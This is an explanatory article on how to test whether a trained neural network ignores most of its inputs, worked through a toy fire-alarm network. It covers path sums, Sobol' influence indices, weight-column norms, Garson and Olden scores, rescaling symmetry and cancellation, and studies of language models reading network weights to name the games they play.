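# Testing whether a trained neural network ignores most of its input and acts as a simple detector

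## What it means for a network to ignore an input

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. The list might hold the readings of three sensors, the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or a text converted into numbers. The constants inside the function start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right answers. Training does not require the network to use every input. A network with a hundred inputs can end up using only one or two of them, often because those were enough to get the training examples right, and its score on similar examples will be no lower as a result.

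People then say that the network "ignores" the rest of its input. This can mean at least three different claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

### Weights, units and activations

A network is built from units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds another constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit whose only input is x1, with weight 2 and bias −1, computes ReLU(2x1 − 1), which is zero until x1 passes 0.5 and then rises with slope 2.

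A network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the inputs, each later layer takes the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. The units between the inputs and the last layer are called hidden units. A unit's activation is the value it produces on a given input. Activations change from one input to the next, while weights and biases stay fixed after training. So in principle the network's behaviour on every possible input can be worked out from its weights and biases, while a record of activations covers only the inputs that have been run.

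In practice, weights are hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and says that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what a model was trained to do. It helps to start with a network small enough to work out on paper.

### A toy alarm

For example, a fire alarm might use a network with three inputs, three hidden units and one output. The inputs, each between 0 and 1, are smoke density (x1), temperature (x2) and the hour of the day (x3).

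h1 = ReLU(2x1 − 1), h2 = ReLU(3x2), h3 = ReLU(3x2)

output = 4h1 + h2 − h3 − 1

The alarm sounds when the output is positive. Someone glancing at the wiring would see temperature feeding two of the three hidden units, with weights of 3 against smoke's 2, and might take the thing for a heat detector with a smoke sensor attached. But h2 and h3 always have the same value, and the output adds one and subtracts the other, so they cancel at every temperature. What remains is

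output = 4 · ReLU(2x1 − 1) − 1.

When x1 is 0.5 or less, the ReLU returns zero and the output is −1. Above 0.5, the output is 4(2x1 − 1) − 1 = 8x1 − 5. The output is positive, and the alarm sounds, exactly when x1 > 0.625, so the network acts only as a smoke detector.

### Three claims in one word

The hour has no weight leading out of it at all. That is the most literal way for a network to ignore an input, and Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, give a formula for it. They were training networks to infer which variables cause which, and needed a guarantee that a given output could not depend on a given input. A path, in their sense, is a chain of weights, one per layer, running from input i to output k. Multiply the absolute values of the weights along the chain, and the product is zero exactly when the chain has a zero weight somewhere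 in it. The sum of these products over all the chains comes out of a single matrix product:

C = |W(L+1)| … |W(2)| |W(1)|

Here W(1) is the table of first-layer weights, W(2) is the next table, and so on through L hidden layers to the output. The bars replace every weight with its absolute value. If the entry C_ki is zero, no path of non-zero weights leads from input i to output k. Biases do not appear because they carry no input. For the alarm, the entries are 4 × 2 = 8 for smoke, 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6 for temperature and 0 for the hour.

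Temperature scores 6, then, and has no effect whatever. A zero in C is sufficient for independence but not necessary, since taking absolute values stops the two temperature paths from cancelling in the formula as they do in the network. Exact zeros are also scarce. Even the procedure of Lachapelle and colleagues, which drives entries towards zero on purpose, gets there only up to numerical precision, and they cut an input off for good once its entry falls below 0.0001. (*CoNNect* (2025) uses the same sum over paths to guide pruning, the deletion of weights that a network can do without.)

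What most people want to know is whether the output ever changes with the input. Write f for the network, R for a stated range of inputs and δ for a stated tolerance. The claim is then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in R that differ only in input i.

An input that satisfies this condition is an *ignored input* over the range R. With δ = 0, the output never changes. Temperature meets the condition with δ = 0 over any range.

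Whether an input counts as ignored depends on the range R. If R stops at x1 = 0.5, smoke also counts as ignored, with δ = 0, so an engineer who tested the alarm only in fairly clean air would correctly conclude that it ignores smoke over that range. A wider range can also make an ignored input decisive. Suppose the network had a fourth unit, ReLU(x3 − 1), with a large weight into the output. That unit stays at zero while the hour runs from 0 to 1, but if an installer feeds in the hour as a number from 0 to 24, the unit becomes active above 1 and the hour strongly affects the output.

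The weakest claim concerns typical data. It needs a probability distribution over inputs and a tolerated rate ε:

Pr[ |f(x) − f(x with input i redrawn)| > δ ] ≤ ε

For a yes/no output, this is the probability that redrawing the input flips the decision. Suppose the smoke reading in a building exceeds the alarm's threshold of 0.625 once in a thousand times. If we replace the smoke value in one reading with another from the building's records, the decision changes only if exactly one of the two values is above the threshold. The probability of this is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%. If "rarely" means less than 1%, the alarm counts as ignoring smoke, even though smoke is the only thing it responds to.

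The claims are in order of strength. If no path connects an input to the output, changing that input cannot change the output over any range. If the output cannot change over a range, it will not change on data from within that range. Neither implication holds in reverse, because temperature is a counterexample to one and smoke to the other.

### Measuring influence

The trouble with smoke in the quiet building is that nearly everything about that alarm is rare, including the alarm itself. A better measure compares the effect of one input with how much the output varies in total:

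total influence of input i = E[Var(f | all other inputs)] / Var(f)

The numerator is the variance of the output when input i varies and every other input is fixed, averaged over many settings of the other inputs. Dividing it by the output's overall variance gives the total Sobol' index, a number between 0 and 1. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) describes this index as the share of the variance that remains once all the other inputs are known. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) credits the original index to Sobol' in 1993 and the total version to Homma and Saltelli in 1996, who wanted to capture an input's effect in combination with others as well as its effect alone.

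Suppose the output is yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, and that with the other inputs fixed, the network answers yes with probability q as input i varies. The variance of the output is then q(1 − q), and two independent draws of input i give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). The numerator is therefore half the probability that redrawing input i flips the decision. By the same argument, the denominator is half the probability that redrawing every input flips it. In the quiet building both probabilities are about 0.2%, so their ratio is 1 and smoke has full influence. The probability of a flip is useful alongside the ratio because it measures how often smoke makes a difference in that building, while the ratio measures how much of the alarm's variation depends on smoke.

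With the three inputs drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1, the alarm looks like this:

| Input | Sum over paths (C) | Largest change in output | Total influence on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, smoke | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| x2, temperature | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computer scientists use a related definition for functions whose inputs are bits. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, defines the influence of a bit as the probability that flipping it flips the output. Redrawing a fair bit leaves it unchanged half the time, so the flip rate under redrawing is half O'Donnell's figure. A function uses exactly those bits whose influence is above zero, and *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (2026) relies on this fact. *On the Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2010) points out that the literature has no single definition for inputs other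 than bits, and the choice can matter a good deal. A definition that counts how often some other smoke value would change the alarm's decision gives 100%, while one that redraws the smoke value uniformly from 0 to 1 gives 47%.

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. The formula lets input i vary only as it does in the data when the other inputs are fixed. If smoke and temperature always rose and fell together, fixing the temperature would also fix the smoke level, so smoke's total influence would be zero, although the network uses only smoke. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) gives a simple example, f = x1 + x2, where the inputs are normal variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each input then has total influence (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.98, each has a total influence of 1%, while the two together have 100%.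 Either input can replace the other, so dropping one loses little accuracy, but dropping both loses the whole function.

Testing what the *network* uses therefore requires redrawing the input independently of the others. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018), a paper on networks that sort particle collisions, does this for single neurons. It swaps one input for another value from the data and averages the change in the neuron's output, treating the inputs as independent as an approximation. When inputs are correlated, this procedure and the conditional formula measure different things, so anyone reporting an influence figure should say which one they used.

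### Few inputs, and a short rule

Ignoring most inputs is half of what people mean when they call a network a simple detector. The other half concerns what it does with the inputs it keeps. A *narrow detector* is a network for which

f(x) ≈ g(a few inputs),

where g is a short rule and the sign ≈ stands for a stated error. For the toy alarm, g is "x1 > 0.625" and the error in the decision is zero.

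Theorists call a function that depends on only k of its n inputs a k-junta. *Testing k-submodularity* (2026) gives a definition that is not limited to bits, requiring that f(x) = f(y) whenever x and y agree on the chosen k inputs. Influence measures how close a network is to being a k-junta. Hart and Gremaud prove that the total influence of a group of inputs, taken together, equals the smallest relative squared error that any function of the remaining inputs can achieve in approximating the original function. If 97 of a network's 100 inputs have a joint influence of 0.03, the best function of the other three approximates the network with a squared error equal to 3% of the network's variance. For yes/no functions of random bits, a result in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) implies that if redrawing all the discarded bits at once flips the decision with probability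 below ε, some function of the kept bits agrees with the original on more than 1 − ε of all inputs.

Both results guarantee that a g exists, but not that it is simple. Suppose there are a hundred inputs, each +1 or −1, and the output is the product of the first three. This is their parity: +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The function ignores the other 97 inputs, yet no threshold on a weighted sum can reproduce it. In a threshold rule, raising a given input always pushes the decision in the same direction or leaves it unchanged, whereas raising x1 in the parity function turns the output up or down depending on x2 and x3 (the argument appears among the exercises in O'Donnell, 2021). Knowing one or two of the three inputs does not improve one's guess at the output, so a check that examined each input by itself would find nothing, although each of the three has a total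 influence of 1.

A plain sum of a hundred inputs is the reverse case, a rule that fits on one line but uses every input. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, each has a total influence of 1/100, and discarding half of them loses half the variance. Majority votes behave similarly. O'Donnell gives the influence of one voter among n as roughly √(2/(πn)), which is about 8% for 101 voters. If inputs were judged individually and discarded when their influence was below 10%, all 101 would be discarded.

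Parity on three inputs is still a narrow detector if a table of eight rows counts as a short rule. Whether it does is a choice that researchers should make before they inspect the network.

### What to settle before looking

We also have to specify which inputs the claim covers, and whether it covers them one at a time or together. This choice makes no difference for an exact claim over a range in which each input can vary freely. If changing the temperature never affects the output, and changing the hour never does either, then changing one after the other has no effect. But if the claim tolerates a small effect from each input, those effects can add up. For example, 97 inputs that can each move the output by 0.01 may together move it by 0.97.

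The claim must also state the range of values it covers, both for the inputs thought to be ignored and for all the others, since an input can have no effect at one setting of the other inputs and change the result at another. The size of change that counts depends on whether the claim is about the output number or the decision. When smoke in the toy alarm rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the output goes from 0.6 to 2.2, but the alarm sounds throughout. When smoke rises from 0.62 to 0.63, the output only goes from −0.04 to 0.04, but that is enough to set off the alarm.

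Finally, the claim must be one that some possible result would refute. One non-zero entry in C refutes "no path". A flip rate above ε refutes "rarely changes", provided the data and sample size were chosen beforehand. For the toy alarm, a testable claim is that at any smoke level from 0 to 1, changing the temperature and hour within their ranges never alters the decision. Two readings with the same smoke level would refute this if one set off the alarm and the other did not.

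## Reading the first layer of weights

An input can affect a network only through its outgoing weights, so it makes sense to start there. When every input connects to every first-layer unit, these weights form a table with one row per unit and one column per input. For example, the smoke column holds every weight that carries the smoke reading into the network. If a column contains only zeros, the network cannot respond to that input. If it contains only tiny numbers, the network probably responds to that input weakly, but this needs checking.

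### Measuring the columns

The usual measure of a column's size is its *column norm*: square each weight in the column, add up the squares and take the square root. For input i,

norm of column i = √(w_1i² + w_2i² + … + w_mi²)

where w_ji is the weight from input i to unit j, and m is the number of units. A column with the weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5.

The next step is to multiply each norm by the input's standard deviation, because even a large weight on an input that barely varies has little effect. Input i adds w_ji·x_i to unit j's sum, and the standard deviation of this term is |w_ji| times that of x_i. Squaring these standard deviations, adding the squares over all units and taking the square root gives the column norm times the standard deviation of x_i.

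Ranking inputs by column norm without multiplying by their standard deviations can reverse the order. Suppose one input has a column norm of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 100, while another has a norm of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second input's norm is fifty times larger, but the products are 2 and 0.1, so the first input's score is twenty times larger. Such differences often come only from the choice of units. If an engineer switches a pressure gauge from kilopascals to pascals, every reading becomes a thousand times larger, and the network needs weights a thousand times smaller on that input to compute the same function. The column norm falls by a factor of a thousand, but the product stays the same.

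Many developers avoid the problem by standardising the inputs before training, which means subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every input then has a standard deviation of 1, so the raw norms are comparable.

Multiplying an input's column norm by its standard deviation works well for claims about typical data but poorly for claims about rare events. An input that equals 1 on one example in ten thousand, and 0 on all the others, has a standard deviation of 0.01. If its column norm is 10, it scores only 0.1, even though it shifts the units a lot on that one example. For a claim about every value in a range, multiplying the norm by the width of the range works better. An input that never varies in the data acts as an extra bias and scores zero whatever its weights are, so the score doesn't show what would happen if that input started to vary.

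Sorting the scores ranks the inputs. If the inputs form a grid, like the pixels of an image or the squares of a board, colouring each position by its score gives a map of where the first layer has strong weights.

Such a map needs a separate column for each position, which image networks often lack. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so no column belongs to a single pixel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) recommend drawing first-layer weights directly as pictures, because they connect to the red, green and blue of the image. Deeper layers are harder to read this way because their inputs are the activations of other units, and a picture of the weights means little until we know what those units respond to.

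### Why unused inputs tend to have weak columns

Training adjusts a weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. Write E for the error on one example and z_j for the sum inside unit j, before the activation function. Raising w_ji by a small amount raises z_j by x_i times that amount, so

∂E/∂w_ji = (∂E/∂z_j) · x_i

The first factor is the unit's error signal, which measures how much the error would change if the unit's sum went up. It is the same for every weight entering the unit. The second factor is the value of the input.

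If an input is zero in every training example, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so those weights keep their random initial values. For example, the corner pixels are blank in every image in the standard dataset of handwritten digits, so a network trained on that dataset learns nothing about those pixels.

An irrelevant input that does vary produces gradients, but they push its weights up about as often as down, so most of the pushes cancel. The weights still drift a little at random, and they also pick up any pattern that the input happens to share with the right answers in the training set. Smaller training sets contain more of these accidental patterns. Another reason to standardise inputs is that the weights of an irrelevant input whose average is far from zero can get a steady push early in training, because the network can use that input as a second bias.

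Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a weight that receives no other updates loses one part in 100,000 per step. After 100,000 steps it has about 37% of its starting value left, and after a million it has less than 0.01%. The weights of a useful input shrink too, but gradient updates counteract the decay.

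It follows that zero is often the wrong benchmark for a weak column. Without weight decay, or with too little of it, an untouched column has the size it had at the start. A common scheme draws each starting weight at random with a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs. For a first layer with 500 inputs and 32 units, the typical starting norm is

√(32 × 2/500) ≈ 0.36.

By chance alone, the norms of 500 such columns would range from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. A column norm of 0.4 is therefore no evidence that the network uses an input, and the order of columns within that range is random. If a copy of the starting weights was saved, they can be subtracted from the final ones. For an input that was always zero, the difference is exactly zero if training used no weight decay. Without a saved copy, the columns for inputs known to be blank in the training data, such as the corner pixels, show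 what an untrained column looks like.

A weak column can also belong to an input that the network relies on. Suppose two inputs always have the same value. Their weights then receive the same gradient at every step, and if the task needs a combined weight of 1, each ends up at about 0.5. Ten copies would have about 0.1 each. Weight decay encourages this sharing because it penalises squared weights, and 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0². A cut-off of 0.2 would discard all ten copies and the whole signal with them. This situation is not rare, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly copies of one another. When inputs are known to be duplicates, adding their columns together before taking the norm solves the problem.

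### Maps of networks that play games

In November 2026, several groups examined the same four small networks. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had trained them at MIT to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They gave each network's 17,253 weights as plain numbers to OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra and asked which game the network played. Astra, which had no tools and could not run the network, named Breakout with 99% confidence.

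The first layer of these networks is unusually easy to read because each input corresponds to a known square and a known kind of object. The board is a 10 × 10 grid, and each square has five inputs, called channels, with labels such as agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. The first layer connects these 500 inputs to 32 units, so it has 16,000 weights, about 93% of all the numbers in the file.

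The next day, the software engineer Sean Goedecke did it with three lines of Python in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026). The code loads the first-layer weights, arranges them as five boards with 32 weights per square, and takes the norm of each set of 32. It does not multiply by a standard deviation, and there is little need to here, because the inputs all mark whether an object is in a square and so share a scale. The norm measures how far the 32 sums move when an object appears in that square. Goedecke thought anyone shown the resulting heatmaps without labels would recognise at least three of the games. A commenter on Hacker News disagreed, which Goedecke attributed to unfamiliarity with the toy games that researchers use.

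A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London then drew the same maps as part of a three-day replication, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). In the agent channel, Breakout's paddle is visible as a row along the bottom of the board and Pong's as a column. Pac-Man's agent channel shows the corridors of a maze. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, has a vertical band up the middle, and its reward channel has a row at the top. The team attributes the pattern to the gradient rule, under which a square where an object never appeared during training keeps its small initial weights. The map is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object went.

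For the same reason, a strong column in a game map is evidence that the object was there during training and that the weights changed, but it doesn't show whether the network's choices depend on that object. Goworek and colleagues also scaled the colours separately for each channel, from its smallest norm to its largest. A channel that the network hardly used would therefore still appear in the full range of colours, and a dark square in one channel may have a smaller norm than a pale square in another.

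#### Do language models read the same thing?

Goworek and colleagues repeated the MIT experiment three times with Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Both models named the right game in all 12 cases. The researchers then shuffled the weights within each table, which kept every number but destroyed the arrangement. The heatmaps lost their patterns, and both models' accuracy fell to chance.

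Without the shuffled-weights control, it would be easy to overestimate what a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. A few successes can also mislead. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking about an hour for each. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts at the four games, far less often than Willison's three runs alone would suggest. It was right in 17 of 116 attempts on shuffled weights, so it was getting some information from the real weights.

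The shuffling test shows that the models use the arrangement of the weights, but it can't show whether they use any information beyond the layout of the board, because shuffling destroys all the structure in the weights at once. So Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games, with the same grid and training method, and compared the maps with the rules of each game.

| Game | What the map shows | Rules that do not appear in the map |
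|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship, which shoots at it | Reward along the bottom row | The ship fires the bullets |
| Whac-A-Mole: the agent walks to a hole and hits the mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid | The "do nothing" action hits the mole |
| A shooter moves along the middle row and fires up or down | An agent that stays on one row | "Up" and "down" fire shots, and missed shots wrap around the screen |

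Astra looked at each network three times and recovered the layout every time. This was enough for it to identify Whac-A-Mole in all three runs, but it wrongly inferred that the agent collected moles by stepping on them. Because the hitting action had the lowest bias, Astra also mistook it for one that the agent avoids. Astra called the asteroid game Frogger each time. It described the asteroid's route almost exactly, as going down, steering around moving hazards and reaching a moving target at the bottom, but missed that the hazards came from the target.

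Astra did better in one of its three runs on the shooter. It noticed that the agent never left its row yet had strong, specialised weights for "up" and "down". It reasoned that those actions must do something else, and proposed with 64% confidence that they fired at targets above and below. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch. The weights did contain a clue to the shooting, but it was not in the map.

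Unsurprisingly, the maps leave these rules out. A column norm discards the sign of every weight, so a square that attracts the agent can look the same as one that repels it. It also combines all 32 units into one number and includes nothing from the later layers, which turn the first layer's output into an action. Some of the missing rules describe the game rather than the network. For example, a missed shot wraps around the screen, but the weights reflect this only if it changed what the agent learned to do.

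The most useful example of ignored inputs is an earlier Whac-A-Mole network, which Goworek and colleagues had trained for ten million steps instead of a billion. It used only six of the nine holes. Astra named exactly those six, although it mistook the game for a treasure hunt. If Astra had recognised Whac-A-Mole and filled in the rest from memory, it would have listed all nine.

This case may also need a different explanation from the blank squares. The game has moles in all nine holes, so the reward inputs for the other three were probably active at some point in training. If so, their columns received gradients but stayed weak because ten million steps were not enough for the agent to learn what to do there. A weak column looks the same whether the input never varied or the network had not yet learned to use it. The two networks are consistent with this explanation, since the one trained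 longer produced a map with all nine holes. But this is limited evidence from a short project. The language models under study wrote most of the code, and nobody independently reviewed it.

### Older formulas, and training that empties columns

People were trying to rank inputs by their weights long before there were language models to help. The reference page for NeuralNetTools' *olden*, a function in the statistical language R, traces the practice to an article by Garson in 1991. Garson's formula goes one step further than the column norm, because it takes account of the weights leaving each unit as well. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, write v_j for the weight from unit j to the output. The score of input i is

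G_i = Σ_j |v_j| · |w_ji| / (|w_j1| + |w_j2| + … + |w_jn|)

The formula gives each unit a fixed importance, |v_j|, and divides it among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of the weights connecting them to that unit. Dividing each G_i by the total over all inputs turns the scores into percentages. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of how to break down plant matter, used the formula this way to rank six inputs.

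Olden and Jackson proposed a simpler score in 2002, which keeps the signs:

O_i = Σ_j w_ji · v_j

The score is positive if the input tends to raise the output and negative if it tends to lower it. Garson's percentages omit the sign. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* gives the weights of a network that estimates the concentration of one chemical from two electric currents, and ranks the currents by Garson's method. In the first three hidden units of its table, the products for one current are all positive and those for the other are all negative, so the two currents push the estimate in opposite directions at those units.

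At first there was little evidence for either formula, because nobody knows the true importance of the inputs in a typical real data set. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, therefore used simulated data in which they had set the importance of each input. The signed products recovered the true ranking better than Garson's formula did, which made them popular. However, *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors*, which uses the signed products to rank genes, says that no method of this kind counts as a gold standard.

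If the hidden units had no activation function, the network would be a linear formula and O_i would be exactly the coefficient of input i, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out. With ReLU units, O_i is less reliable because the products of weights can cancel even when their effects on the output do not. For example, a network with one input and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has products 1 and −1, so the score is 0, but the output is |x|, which depends on x. The effects don't cancel because the two units are never active at the same time. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in an image classifier. Some of its units respond to the boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Multiplying out the weights for the two cases gives a total near zero, as if fine texture had no effect on these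 units, when it can excite or inhibit them depending on where it is.

Another line of work changes the training so that the columns are easier to read afterwards. Ordinary weight decay pulls on a weight in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks, and the weight never quite reaches zero. The group lasso instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the column norms:

training error + λ · (norm of column 1 + … + norm of column n)

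Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty now shrinks a column's norm by the same amount at each step, however small the column gets. If that amount is 0.0001, a column that starts with a norm of 0.36 and doesn't help fit the data reaches zero after 3,600 steps. In practice, the training procedure has to set the column to exactly zero once its norm is smaller than that amount, since otherwise it would keep jumping back and forth across zero.

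LassoNet, a later method, adds a direct connection from each input to the output, with its own coefficient. It limits the size of every first-layer weight from that input to a fixed multiple of the coefficient's size. A penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero, and when one reaches zero, the limit makes the input's whole column of first-layer weights zero too. By increasing the penalty gradually, a researcher can rank the inputs by how long their coefficients stay nonzero.

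Both methods produce columns that are exactly zero, so it is certain that the network ignores the corresponding inputs. They are less helpful with duplicates. If two inputs are identical, the group lasso penalty is the same whether the weight is split evenly between them or placed entirely on one, so the starting values can determine which input survives. Neither method helps with a network that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way. Such networks rarely contain exact zeros. For example, Goworek and colleagues examined a network trained to play Breakout and found that nearly all of its weights were non-zero.

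### The alarm's columns

The toy alarm is small enough to check by hand. The smoke input has one outgoing weight, 2, so its column norm is 2. The temperature input has two outgoing weights of 3, so its norm is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. The hour input has no outgoing weights, so its norm is 0.

Scaling each score by its input's standard deviation does not change the order. If each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is about 0.29, and the scores become 0.58 for smoke, 1.22 for temperature and 0 for the hour. The score for the hour is correct, but temperature scores more than twice as high as smoke, even though the alarm's output does not depend on temperature.

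## Following the weights through to the output

Column norms are misleading for the toy alarm because they cover only the first layer's weights. Temperature has the largest column norm, but its effect disappears in the next layer, where h2 and h3 cancel.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. Multiply the weight and bias going into h1 by 0.01, and its outgoing weight by 100:

before: 4 · ReLU(2x1 − 1)

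after: 400 · ReLU(0.02x1 − 0.01)

These are equal for every value of x1, because ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s. But smoke's column norm has fallen from 2 to 0.02, while temperature's is still 4.24, more than 200 times larger. Anyone ranking the inputs by column norm might well discard smoke, the only input that affects the alarm.

### One function, many sets of weights

The change to h1 is an example of *rescaling symmetry*, which every ReLU unit has. Swapping units within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

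In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters to programs that classify networks by their weights. They trained 480 small ReLU networks, each to compute from a point's two coordinates whether the point lies inside a particular shape. There were six kinds of shape. They then built several classifiers, which they call readers, to identify the kind of shape from a network's weights, and tested them on 120 networks they had held back.

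One reader classified 96.7% of the test networks correctly from summary statistics of their weights. The researchers then reordered each network's units and rescaled them by random powers of two between 1/16 and 16, which left every picture unchanged. The same reader's accuracy fell to 24.2%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. A more elaborate reader, designed to ignore the order of the units, fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, so the rescaling was enough to cause the drop.

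The repair is simple. Take the length r of the list made up of a unit's incoming weights and its bias, divide all of those numbers by r, and multiply the outgoing weight by r. For h1 in the alarm, r is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and the unit's contribution becomes

8.94 · ReLU(0.894x1 − 0.447).

The version with the tiny weights normalises to exactly the same expression. With normalised weights, the statistics reader scored 97.5% on both the original and the altered networks. A reader that used only each network's output at 81 points, and none of its weights, scored 100% on both.

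Normalising removes differences of scale but not cancellation. In the alarm, it turns h2 and h3 into identical units with outgoing weights of 3 and −3. We can then merge them into one unit with an outgoing weight of 3 − 3 = 0, which shows that the temperature has no effect on the output. Merging works only when the cancelling units are identical after normalising.

Language models that read weights may also be sensitive to rescaling, though the evidence is weaker. Cha and colleagues gave 60 of the shape networks to Astra and to a second model, Sol, three times in their original form and three times after reordering and rescaling. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for Astra and from 86.7% to 79.4% for Sol. But the models often changed their answers even when the weights stayed the same. Astra's answers disagreed 13.3% of the time when it read the same original file twice, and 15.7% of the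 time when it read an original and its altered version. The researchers found no significant difference in the pattern of answers for either model (p = 0.162), but they caution that three repeats give the test little power.

### How often does this happen in practice?

Extreme rescaling is unlikely to arise in ordinary training with weight decay, which penalises squared weights. For h1, the squares of the incoming and outgoing weights sum to 2² + 4² = 20 in the original alarm and to about 160,000 in the rescaled one. But anyone can rescale a finished network with a few lines of code, so a network from an unknown source may have been rescaled after training.

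Cancellation is harder to rule out because the units involved need not be copies. Suppose a network should output x1. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, two units are enough: ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1). Four units can compute the same thing while every one of them uses x2:

½ReLU(x1 + x2) − ½ReLU(−x1 − x2) + ½ReLU(x1 − x2) − ½ReLU(x2 − x1)

The first pair gives ½(x1 + x2) and the second gives ½(x1 − x2), so x2 cancels when the two are added. Both inputs have a column norm of 2, and no two units are alike.

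Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. When the target is a weighted sum of the inputs and the network has no biases, a network with two hidden units can fit the target exactly in only one way, apart from reordering and rescaling the units. With four or more units, there are infinitely many exact fits in which units point in irrelevant directions and cancel out in the output. A network that reached one of these fits would stay there, because its error and gradients would all be zero.

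They prove that training avoids these fits if the starting weights are small enough. At first the network's output is close to zero, and the target pulls each unit's weights towards the relevant direction with a force that does not depend on the unit's current direction. The irrelevant part of the weights gets no such pull, so it stays near its starting size while the rest grows. Weight decay would favour the same outcome, because the fits without cancellation have the smallest sum of squared weights. When each unit is rescaled to minimise this sum, the total is 4 for the two-unit network above and about 5.7 for the four-unit network.

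The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and a linear target. It suggests that heavy cancellation is less likely in networks trained from small initial weights, but a particular network still needs checking.

### Removing units that never fire

A good place to start is with units that are inactive over the whole stated range, since their weights inflate the column norms without affecting the output. If each input can vary freely between a lowest and a highest value, the largest sum a unit can receive is

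b + Σ max(w_i · low_i, w_i · high_i)

A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the top of its range, and a negative weight when its input is at the bottom. If the total is zero or less with every input set this way, the unit always outputs zero, and we can delete it.

Suppose a unit receives temperature and hour, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 1. If its bias is −2.1, its sum can never exceed 1 + 1 − 2.1 = −0.1, so it never fires. If the bias is −1.98, the largest possible sum is 0.02, and the unit fires when both inputs are very close to 1. With evenly spread inputs this happens about once in 5,000 readings, so there is an 82% chance that the unit would never fire in a test on 1,000 random readings. Calculating the largest possible sum gives the right answer for both biases without running the network.

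The result depends on the hour's range. If the hour runs from 0 to 24 instead, even the unit with a bias of −2.1 can receive a sum of 22.9. The extra unit ReLU(x3 − 1) considered earlier is inactive while the hour stays between 0 and 1. We can therefore delete it over that range, which disconnects the hour from the output.

For inputs between −1 and 1, the bound is the bias plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Cha and colleagues used this form to bound how much a stored picture could change when they rounded the weights to six digits. A similar calculation with min in place of max finds units whose sum never goes below zero. Over this input range, these units are always active, so they behave as if they had no activation function.

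For deeper layers, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. This is a basic form of abstract interpretation, a technique from software checking that replaces individual values with sets guaranteed to contain them. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes how an analyser called AI² applied it to neural networks in 2018. If a property holds for the whole set, it holds for every input the set covers. But the sets are often too large. In the alarm, h2 and h3 both range from 0 to 3, so interval arithmetic allows h2 − h3 to be anything from −3 to 3, although its true value is always 0. Any deeper unit identified as inactive from these bounds is inactive, but other inactive units may not be identified.

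### Multiplying the layers together

If a network has no activation functions, multiplying its weight tables gives the exact effect of every input. With the ReLUs removed, the alarm has an output table of (4, 1, −1) and rows of (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 0) in its first layer. The product is

(4 · 2, 1 · 3 − 1 · 3, 0) = (8, 0, 0).

Temperature gets 0 because this calculation keeps the signs, whereas the sum over paths C drops them and gave it 6. Rescaling doesn't change the result, since 400 × 0.02 is also 8. In a linear network, an input is ignored exactly when its column in the product of the weight matrices is zero.

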